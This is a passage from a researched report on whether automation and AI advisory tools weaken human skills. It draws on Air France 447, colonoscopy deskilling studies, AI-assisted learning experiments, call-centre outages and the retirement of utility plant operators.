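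The co-pilot at the controls moved his sidestick almost fully left and right to keep the wings level, and he pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed quickly and lost about 50 knots. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:49 he had the roll under control and the wing had not stalled.

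Two seconds later the stall warning began, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilot applied full power and raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. By the time the captain came back, a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was losing 10,000 feet a minute. The recordings stop at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

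Manual control was poor, and the BEA attributed the "abrupt and excessive" first inputs to shock, unfamiliar control behaviour and a lack of practical training. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and routine flights gave them no chance to learn because airliners cruise on autopilot. The evidence therefore fits never having learned that skill (never-skilling) better than having lost it (deskilling).

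Both pilots had also made few recent landings. The co-pilot at the controls had made one in the previous thirty days. His colleague had last landed an A330 on 9 March, before flying the outward leg of this trip to keep his qualification valid. Haslbeck and Hörmann associate this kind of limited practice with less accurate approaches. However, more landings would have taught either man little about how the aircraft handles at 35,000 feet.

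Poor manual flying does not explain why nobody identified the stall. The co-pilots noticed within about ten seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but neither called for the relevant procedure or ever mentioned the stall warning. The captain, who was not flying, did not recognise the stall either. At the start of the stall, recovery required pushing the nose down and keeping it there, which is not a delicate movement. The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, in which case raising the nose would have seemed right.

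The instruments added to the confusion. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it came back when the co-pilot later lowered the nose. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and reappeared, and at times they indicated that the nose should go up. The BEA thought it likely that the co-pilot tried to follow them, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed required crews to switch the flight director off. The crew therefore had a tool outage, because they knew the autopilot had gone, and probably also automation bias, because the flight director was still giving guidance.

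Poor handling put the aircraft in danger, and it stayed in danger because the crew did not understand its state. Each problem also made the other worse. The BEA thought handling the aircraft probably took all the co-pilot's attention, which left him little for working out what was wrong. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants.

The BEA found that other crews who had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before 2009 had also not applied the emergency manoeuvre, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Their aircraft had stayed close to their intended paths, so the manufacturer, the airline and the regulators considered the risk under control. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, fourteen of sixteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but they knew they were in an experiment, and a simulator cannot reproduce the shock of a real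 failure at night.

### Regulators encourage practice but do not count it

In January 2013, the FAA told airlines in a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, and noted that extra crew on long flights can leave some pilots with less practice. EASA, the European regulator, followed in April with a bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013). Neither document's recommendations were mandatory.

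That November, the FAA issued a binding rule requiring pilots to practise hand-flown arrivals and departures, slow flight, stall recovery and the loss of reliable airspeed in a simulator. The Air France crew had faced both a stall and unreliable airspeed. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

The inspector general's auditors found that the FAA had no method for determining how often airline pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis backed this up. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two analysed their own data on autopilot use, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it restricted hand flying to "low-threat" environments, and its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew in them. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified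 how much time pilots should spend on manual skills.

The DOT Office of Inspector General asked the FAA for standards to determine whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 rule. The office replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's new requirements were sufficient, and left the recommendation open.

A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), went further than the first by treating manual flight as a thinking skill as well as a physical one. It encouraged pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. It also advised airlines against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the number.

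Haslbeck and Hörmann's results suggest that more practice is better, but they don't show how much is enough. Finding that amount requires recording how often pilots fly by hand and comparing it with how well they perform. US rules already set a crude minimum of three take-offs and landings in ninety days, but it does not cover navigation or diagnosis.

The FAA's broader guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flight, managing automation, and monitoring. It too consists of recommended practices, and the agency still lists it as active. The European regulator has since announced an overhaul of how it approves flight simulators, which the trade publisher Halldale reported in *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification'* (2026). The new standards match each training task to a device capable of teaching it. Better simulators could help pilots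 prepare for rare failures, but the standards do not settle how much manual practice a pilot needs.

### Accident rates fell anyway

Flying became much safer over the decades in which automation spread. The inspector general credits automation with part of this improvement, and so does the FAA in the alert that warns about manual skills. Engines, weather forecasting and training also improved over those decades, so automation doesn't explain all of the gain. Even so, Air France 447 is not a good reason for airlines to go back to flying by hand.

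A falling accident rate is still poor evidence that manual skills are intact. Suppose, as an invented example, that a million flights without automation would produce ten crashes. Automation prevents eight of them, but it fails on 100 flights and the crew crashes on one of these, so the total is three. If manual skills then deteriorate until crews crash twice as often after a failure, the total rises to four, still far fewer than the ten without automation.

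The accident rate for all flights mostly reflects how well automation performs when it is working. Measuring whether pilots' manual flying has weakened would require counting the times they took over from the automation and recording how each takeover went, including the many that end safely and are never investigated.

### What a control room shares with a cockpit

In both cockpits and control rooms, attention drifts during long stretches of monitoring, and then many alarms can arrive at once. In the Air France cockpit, one of the alerts sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. A control-room operator could face the same problem when a single failed sensor sets off alarms across several systems.

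Control room operators usually have more time than pilots. Many plant processes take minutes or hours to develop serious problems, and the operator can phone an engineer. The extra time should reduce the harm from shock and clumsy first moves, so the first minute of Air France 447 is a poor guide to most plant failures. Extra time helps less with the navigation errors in Casner and colleagues' experiment, where pilots had the right information in front of them but failed to act on it.

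Control room operators probably retain manual control skills less well than the results from pilots suggest. Pilots fly by hand for part of most trips, and the 747 pilots had learned to do it thoroughly before they relied on automation. An operator who joined an automated plant may have neither advantage. Pilots also see the effects of their actions almost instantly, while operators of a slow process do not. An airline can train hundreds of pilots on one simulator because they fly the same type of aircraft, but a refinery or a regional grid may need its own.

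The AI that utilities are now adding does work more like that of the flight management computer and the alerting system than that of the autopilot. Those two systems keep track of a complicated situation and point out what matters, and the 747 pilots had the most trouble without them.

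## Do AI advisory tools weaken the people who use them?

Researchers have tested how well some doctors who use AI advisory tools perform without them. Much of this research concerns colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the bowel, then inspects the lining on a screen while drawing the camera back out. The doctor is looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the same video and marks anything that resembles a growth. The software is advisory because the doctor still decides what to do about anything it marks.

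Colonoscopy is convenient for studying deskilling because clinics already measure how well doctors search. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. Researchers can compare doctors' rates before and after a clinic introduces AI software, counting only examinations done without it.

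### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies at four Polish centres from roughly three months before and three months after the centres installed detection software. They installed it in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study leaves out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

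The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before the software was introduced, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without it, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. In anywhere from about one patient in 60 to about one in ten, doctors would miss an adenoma they once would have found.

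The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, more than at the other two. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concluded that the best performers had declined the most.

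Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean could explain the pattern between centres. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, so its rate will tend to fall in the next three months even if nothing else changes. The same could be true of the five women, who started well above the men. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain the fall across all 19 doctors, though, because nobody selected them for having high initial rates.

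### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median age of 59 instead of 62), and more of them were men (45.4% instead of 38.0%). Doctors find adenomas more often in men and in older people, so the age difference would tend to lower the detection rate and the larger share of men would tend to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues note that greater use of sedation would also normally have raised it. After adjusting for age and sex, they still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period.

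That reply covers only what the researchers recorded. In more than a third of cases, they did not know why the patient was examined, and they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably still distort the result. She also points out that the paper is unclear about whether the trial randomly assigned all the patients examined without AI in the second period.

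Workload is another possible explanation. The centres did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the fuller schedule may have left doctors more tired or with less time for each patient.

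But Poland had suspended its national bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The figures cover only diagnostic examinations, and some of the extra examinations presumably replaced screening work, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations. The suspension could still have affected the results by changing which patients came in, and Budzyń and colleagues list it as a possible confounder.

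The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Doctors who hurry this stage are likely to find less. Without those times, nobody can tell whether the Polish doctors spent less time searching or noticed less in the same amount of time.

Other measures of their performance did not clearly fall. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider the lack of a clear fall hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill.

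This objection is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas found fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop only narrowly missed statistical significance. Siddique notes that cancers and large polyps are much easier to see than small polyps, so a doctor who has become a little less watchful would probably miss small growths first. The stable figures for advanced growths therefore suggest that the harm to patients was limited, but they are weaker evidence that the doctors searched as well as before.

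With the software on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any software. In randomised trials, such tools raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. If the doctors' skill had not changed and the tool had helped as much as it did in those trials, the rate should have been about 36%.

Unless the tool simply did little at these centres, something seems to have held detection down on all days in the second period. The cause could have been the change in patients, or the software itself, if doctors who had got used to it searched less carefully even when it was on. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards AI as the cause, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the tools' benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors in the comparison group. Zhou replies that this is hard to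 support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists at similar centres that never installed the software, which would have helped to separate these explanations. If that group's detection rates had also dropped that winter, AI could not have been the main cause.

### Lost skill or less effort

Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the fall, even if AI caused all of it. After the software was installed, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, so they were getting regular practice. Osmani doubted that a clinician with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

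Budzyń and colleagues make much the same point when they argue that the passage of time did not affect their results. They say such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change significantly over a short period, which also counts against a rapid loss of skill through AI. Their own explanation is mostly about attitude. They think people who get used to a decision aid become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it.

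They cite two experiments in support. In one, people's eyes moved around the colonoscopy image less when detection software was on. In the other, doctors reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected help from AI. An endoscopist who has learned to wait for the software's mark might keep waiting when the software is unavailable. That is plausible, but the eye-movement experiment measured people while they had the tool, not after they had lost it.

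van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose "skill reallocation" instead. On this view, doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths spend their attention on other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They write that the Polish study shows this already happening. It doesn't, because the study never measured where the doctors directed their attention, and none of the outcomes it did measure clearly improved.

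When a doctor performs worse on a day without AI, the patient is no better off if the cause is low effort rather than lost skill, but the remedy is different. A doctor who is making less effort may recover once the tool is gone for good, or after a reminder to search as though it had never existed, while one who has lost the skill needs practice. The same applies to an operator during a tool outage. A test that compares only average scores cannot distinguish low effort from lost skill.

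Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied to this and other letters in December 2025. They described their study, fairly, as hypothesis-generating and said that clinical trials were needed to establish whether the effect was real. News coverage has often been less careful. For example, Lenharo (2026) writes in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

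### Later endoscopy studies found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period, with colonoscopies from January 2021 to December 2023 at a Japanese hospital that had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to the same number of similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

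The researchers tracked each group of doctors with a cumulative sum, a running score that shows a lasting change in performance as a change in the slope of a line. In rooms without the software, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

This contradicts a general rule that working with AI makes endoscopists worse without it. It does not show that AI improved anyone, since doctors may get better over three years for other reasons. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes its results but notes that it covered one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on the research team. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

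*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, draws a less comforting conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and the cancer rate there was more than double. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the harm would occur while the tool is in use and would not be deskilling. But invasive cancers are hard to overlook, and the centre did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the gap may also mean that more patients with cancer ended up in the rooms without AI.

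The closest thing to a direct test of a tool outage is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. Together they performed 5,013 examinations between late 2021 and mid-2025. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

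| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. Three of the six did worse after losing the software than before they had it, and three did better. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. Most of the gain that appears to remain in the last column disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors had started with rates below the group's average, and they did few examinations in the final phase, which raised that average. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the software had neither taught the doctors anything lasting nor deskilled them.

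For the experienced group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian study could also have overlooked the problem found in Poland, because the Polish doctors seem to have missed mainly less advanced growths and the Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres.

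The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose when working without the software because they had paid little attention to it. It did not help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, partly because its sound signal was disturbing.

Another possible explanation for the difference, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that the Polish doctors switched between having AI and not having it, whereas the Norwegians had lost it for good by the last test. The Polish doctors' decline might therefore fade after the tool is gone, which would fit the idea that they were making less effort. However, the Japanese centre also used AI for only some examinations, and its doctors did not decline, so alternation cannot be the whole explanation.

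Each Norwegian result is also an average over a whole phase, during which most of the doctors did dozens or hundreds of examinations. If a doctor struggled for the first ten and then recovered, the average would barely change. Skill-retention research gives good reason to look at those first attempts separately, since they are the ones that matter when a tool fails suddenly.

Reviewers have found little other evidence. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the endoscopy studies inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study as direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI. Radiologists and pathologists also use software that flags suspicious images, but the argument that it deskills them still rests largely on analogy and on short experiments like the one with mammograms.

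Together, the endoscopy studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill over months to a few years, though a temporary drop in vigilance remains quite possible.

### Learning with a tool from the start

Experienced endoscopists learned to search long before the software existed. People who start out with a tool may never learn the skill. This risk, called never-skilling, is easier to test than deskilling because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, which removes the differences in age and training that usually distort such comparisons.

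Lenharo describes a trial in which Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of the engineers could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had learned. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on how AI affects practice, gives the difference as an effect size of 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer who used AI scored about as well as the 23rd-lowest of 100 engineers who worked without it. The engineers who used AI learned less and did not finish the task significantly faster.

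Engineers who delegated the work to the assistant scored lowest. This part of the result is less secure, because the engineers chose how to use the tool, and those who delegated may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in the code. That is worrying for operators, because fault diagnosis is among the skills they most need when automation fails.

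The trial is limited evidence about operators. It tested the engineers once, soon after a single task, with a quiz rather than actual work. It does not show how much they would have learned after months of working with AI, when they would presumably have had to fix some of its mistakes.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer and larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The students were in about fifty ordinary classes, and the experiment took up four ninety-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *unrestricted generative ai harms high school math learning*.

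One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second had a chatbot much like the standard ChatGPT. A third had a version that drew on teachers' input and, as Knowledge at Wharton describes it, guided students with hints instead of giving them the answer. Both chatbots improved performance during practice. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the standard chatbot got grades 17% lower than the group that had practised without one.

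Bastani and colleagues concluded that these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Hints avoided most of the harm, which suggests that the problem was how the students used AI, not its presence. But students with the hint-giving tutor, despite doing much better during practice, ended up roughly where they would have with a textbook.

Never-skilling is not always harmful, because a better tool can make an old skill unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. His example is less reassuring about outages, when the better tool itself has stopped working.

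### A call centre during tool outages

The best evidence that AI advisory tools don't weaken their users comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while experienced, highly skilled agents gained very little.

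The assistant sometimes went down without warning, which gave the researchers a natural experiment. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, which presents the researchers' own account, reports that during these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed agents who had never had it. The researchers concluded that the tool had helped people learn answers and remember them.

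In a blog summary of the study, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that agents who had used the tool for longer and followed its advice more closely kept the largest gains during outages. This is almost the opposite of the coding trial, in which the people who relied most on AI learned the least. As in that trial, the agents chose how closely to follow the advice, so those most eager to learn may also have used the tool most.

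The study shows that agents did better during outages than they probably would have done had they never used the tool, which is a narrower finding than that they can cope without AI. Agents with five years' experience before the assistant arrived would be a better comparison for veteran operators, and they had gained little from it. The outages also interrupted only occasionally a job that agents did every day, so they do not show what happens after a long break from working out answers alone.

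### Why the results point in different directions

The table sets the six studies side by side.

| Study | People | Tool | Performance without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists | Marked possible growths | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 endoscopists, no beginners | Marked possible growths | Held steady or improved |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 endoscopists, mixed experience | Marked possible growths | No significant change |
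| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | Helped with a coding task | 50%, against 67% for those who never had it |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 school students | Answered questions or gave hints | 17% lower grades with the standard chatbot, little harm with hints |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,179 support agents | Suggested replies | Better than agents who never had it |

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. The endoscopy studies mainly test whether people got worse than they used to be, while the other three test whether people ended up better or worse than others who did not have the tool. No result in the table rules out the possibility that a call-centre novice learns a great deal from AI and still knows less than a veteran who learned without it.

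The knowledge people need to learn also differs. In much customer service work, the useful knowledge is the answer itself. An agent who sends a suggested fix for a login problem and sees it work can use it again the next day. The assistant's suggestions came from patterns in the company's successful conversations, so new agents were in effect reading the best agents' work. The gains were largest for relatively rare problems, which agents would otherwise have had few chances to learn about.

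The answer to one mathematics exercise is of almost no use in the next, so students need the method, which they learn by working through the exercise. They could skip that work with the standard chatbot but not with the hints. Coding seems to be similar, since an engineer can have a working program without understanding why it works, and only discovers that gap when the program breaks. This explanation fits all three studies of learners, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of task directly.

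What people would do without the tool also matters. Students without a chatbot spent the session practising, while agents without an assistant were often stuck or had to ask a manager. AI is therefore likely to harm skills more when it replaces practice than when it replaces waiting for help.

The type of test could also explain part of the gap. The researchers judged the support agents on the job itself, mostly on problems like those they had already seen, while Shen and Tamkin quizzed the engineers on concepts and errors. If the researchers had asked the agents to explain why their fixes worked, or given them a fault that the assistant had never covered, the agents' results might have been closer to the engineers'.

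None of this explains why the endoscopy studies disagree, since their tasks and tools were nearly the same. The flaws in the Polish study may be enough to explain the disagreement. If its result is real, reduced effort explains it better than lost skill, for the reasons given earlier. The evidence for never-skilling is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments, but those experiments tested beginners over hours or weeks.

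### What is missing for control rooms

None of these six studies tested people who run a plant or a grid. Searching a video for growths resembles scanning displays for early signs of a fault, and an endoscopist who loses detection software keeps the same screen and controls, as most operators would. But an endoscopist handles the camera throughout the examination and knows exactly where it is, while an operator may have relied on the tool for the overall picture. If California's Genie failed, the operator might not have read the reports it had been summarising. Nobody in the endoscopy studies had to rebuild situation awareness after losing the software.

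Delay also matters more in a control room than in a colonoscopy. The patient does not usually get worse while the doctor takes a second look, but the process in a control room keeps changing while the operator looks for the cause of an alarm. An operator who takes twice as long may find the cause too late, and a study that records only right and wrong answers would not capture the delay.

Researchers would also struggle to find a control-room equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. The Polish doctors found an adenoma in about one examination in four, yet measuring a six-point fall took more than 1,400 examinations and still left a wide margin of error. Serious faults in a well-run plant are far too rare for a similar measurement. A study would have to use a simulator, or a more common task such as forecasting demand or judging which equipment outages matter.

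Periods of three months, or even three years, are also short compared with a career. Lenharo mentions accountants who had forgotten routine tasks after more than a decade of using automated software, though that software was not AI. Over such a period, experienced staff retire and people who have only worked with the tool replace them, so deskilling and never-skilling would be hard to tell apart.

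The evidence gives most cause for concern about new operators. Whether they learn from an AI advisory tool probably depends on what it shows them. A tool that displays the relevant readings and a good operator's reasoning might teach a trainee, as the call-centre assistant seems to have done. One that gives only a conclusion could leave the trainee unable to diagnose a fault, like the engineers whose code worked but who could not explain its errors. Utilities could test this by training some new operators with the tool and others without it, then giving both groups the same simulated faults with the tool off.

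To study experienced operators, a utility could use an improved version of the Polish design. It would test crews before installing the tool, because it could not measure their earlier performance afterwards. Once the tool was in use, the utility would switch it off on randomly chosen shifts and record performance in the first hour separately from the rest. It would also test crews at a similar control room that had not yet installed the tool.

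## What is lost when experienced utility and plant workers retire?

An operator whose manual skills have faded can usually relearn them faster than a beginner can learn them. When that operator retires, the employer loses this advantage too. Bainbridge worried about the successors of people who had once run plants by hand. It therefore matters how many of those people have already retired and how much of their knowledge their employers have kept.

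### Eligible, planning to retire, and gone

Few people run US power plants and grids. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' job profile *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, revised in August 2026, lists 29,800 power plant operators, 8,600 people who direct the flow of power across the grid, and 5,200 nuclear reactor operators. The bureau's *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators* lists about 132,400 operators for 2024.

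The bureau expects both occupations to shrink over a decade, partly because of automation. It still projects about 3,400 openings a year for power operators and 10,700 for water operators, roughly 8% of jobs in each occupation. All of these openings come from people leaving, but the figures don't separate retirements from moves to other work.

Estimates of retirement alone vary much more. T&D World's *Addressing the Utility Workforce Crisis* says a third to a half of US utility employees will be eligible to retire within five to ten years. Its author works for an industry vendor and gives no source. It is also unclear whether the share refers to all employees or only to the roughly half who are 45 or older. If it refers only to the older group, the share of all employees would be about half as large.

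*The future of the energy workforce*, by IEEE Power & Energy Society and Kearney, draws on a 2024 survey of more than 700 engineers worldwide, about 15% of whom planned to retire within a decade. This is consistent with the trade-press figure, because people who are eligible to retire often keep working, and most utility employees are not engineers. But Utility Dive (2025) reports higher numbers from another survey of retirement plans, by the Association of Energy Engineers, in which 24% of North American respondents intended to retire within five years and another 16.9% within ten.

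The longest series of figures comes from the Center for Energy Workforce Development (CEWD), a consortium of US utilities and their trade associations. Its *2017 Gaps in Energy Workforce Survey Results* (2017) counted people as ready to retire if they were over 63, or over 58 with 25 years of service. These are forecasting assumptions, and someone who meets them might work another five years. By this definition, 11% of plant operators outside nuclear power were ready to retire at the end of 2016, and another 23% would be within ten years.

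Experienced workers also leave for reasons other than retirement. Among plant operators who left this way in 2016, 43% had more than ten years of service. Across the industry, more than 7% of employees left this way in 2022, according to NRECA, the association of rural electric cooperatives.

The table lists these measures separately. The 2024 ages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*, which is based on a household survey, so its totals differ from those in the job profiles.

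| Group | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power plant and grid operators, 2024 | Aged 55 or over | 9,000 of 40,000 (about 23%) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US water operators, 2024 | Aged 55 or over | 27,000 of 107,000 (25%) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US grid dispatchers, 2016 | Aged 53 or over | 29% | CEWD |
| US plant operators outside nuclear, 2016 | Eligible now or within ten years | 34% | CEWD |
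| Power engineers worldwide, 2024 | Planning to retire within ten years | 15% | IEEE Power & Energy Society and Kearney |
| North American energy professionals, 2025 | Intending to retire within ten years | 41% | Utility Dive |
| US utility employees, 2022 | Left that year, not through retirement | Over 7% | NRECA |

### The retirement wave came late

Utilities have expected a wave of retirements for twenty years. FMLink's *Study says inadequate staffing poses threats to utility industry* (2005) reported the consultancy Hay Group's finding that 43% of shift supervisors would be eligible to retire by 2009. More than two-thirds of the companies surveyed had no succession plan for supervisors. Forty utility executives met at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2006 to discuss the problem, and EPRI's *Executive Workshop on the Aging Workforce in the Utility Industry* (2007) records a forecast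 that as many as 60% of experienced workers would retire within five years. CEWD's first survey, in 2007, found that 40% to 60% of skilled workers and engineers could retire by 2012.

The expected wave of retirements did not come on schedule because many workers put off retiring when the economy weakened, according to CEWD's *State of the Energy Workforce*. CEWD's *Gaps in the Energy Workforce Pipeline* (2013) gives the average age of the industry's workers as 45.7 in 2006 and 47.2 at the end of 2012. The average would probably have fallen if half the skilled workforce had retired and younger people had taken their jobs.

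Meanwhile, each new forecast put a large loss of plant operators in the next few years. Randazzo, then CEWD's executive director, estimated that companies might have to replace 37% of plant operators between 2010 and 2015. CEWD's later estimates were 42% for 2013 to 2017 and 39% for 2017 to 2021. All three figures include operators who leave for reasons other than retirement.

Over about fifteen years, though, much of the expected replacement took place. Hiring of plant operators peaked in 2014 and 2015. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of CEWD's 2023 survey, the gap that had worried the consortium "has largely been filled", and 56% of the workforce had less than ten years of service.

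Federal age data also suggest that many experienced operators have left. In 2011, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 28,000 power plant and grid operators aged 45 or over. Those still in the job in 2024 would have been at least 58, but only 9,000 operators were 55 or over that year. So at least about two-thirds of the 2011 group had left the occupation. The same comparison for water operators suggests that at least 17,000 out of 44,000 had left. Estimates for such small occupations are rough, and some of these people may have become supervisors instead of leaving the plant.

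Average length of service falls when experienced workers retire, but also when a new operator leaves after, say, three years and the employer has to start again with another beginner. NRECA's *Survey*, an article on CEWD's 2021 results, reports that people aged 23 to 37 made up 60% of those who left for reasons other than retirement.

In the United States, then, the operators who worked before today's automation have mostly left already. The nuclear industry may be an exception. *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce* (Marler and Heler, 2023) cites forecasts that US labour market conditions will worsen over the next decade and into the 2060s. Power Magazine's *Bridging the Gap* reports an International Energy Agency estimate that retirements outnumber new entrants by 1.7 to 1 in nuclear work and 1.4 to 1 in grid work.

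These surveys count workers and their years of service. They do not measure how well anyone can run a plant, so they cannot show whether plants lost knowledge when workers left.

### What long-serving operators know

Some of a long-serving operator's knowledge is tacit, meaning the operator learned it from experience and has not written it down, and may not be able to. T&D World's examples include the history of particular grid systems and the details of old equipment.

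Some of this knowledge is about how one particular unit behaves. The invented vessel described earlier warms by two degrees for each point on its steam valve, after a ten-minute delay. A manual might give those figures for the vessel as designed. Twenty years later, deposits on the heating surface might have cut the response to one and a half degrees, and a worn valve might stick for the first point of travel. The automatic controller compensates for both problems, so nobody needs to know about them until the controller fails. An operator who then relies on the manual's figures will make adjustments that are too small.

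Operators also learn which readings to distrust. One level gauge might read high for an hour after every cold start, and one alarm might go off whenever a neighbouring pump starts. A newcomer who trusts the gauge could drain a vessel that is already low. This knowledge matters most when an AI advisory tool goes down, because the tool may have been filtering out the bad readings without showing operators.

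The third area is how people ran the plant before it had its current controls. Someone who worked there then may remember which controllers crews had to switch to manual together, or which steady state was easiest to hold by hand. This experience is the most relevant to a long outage and the hardest to replace, because new staff cannot gain it in their normal jobs.

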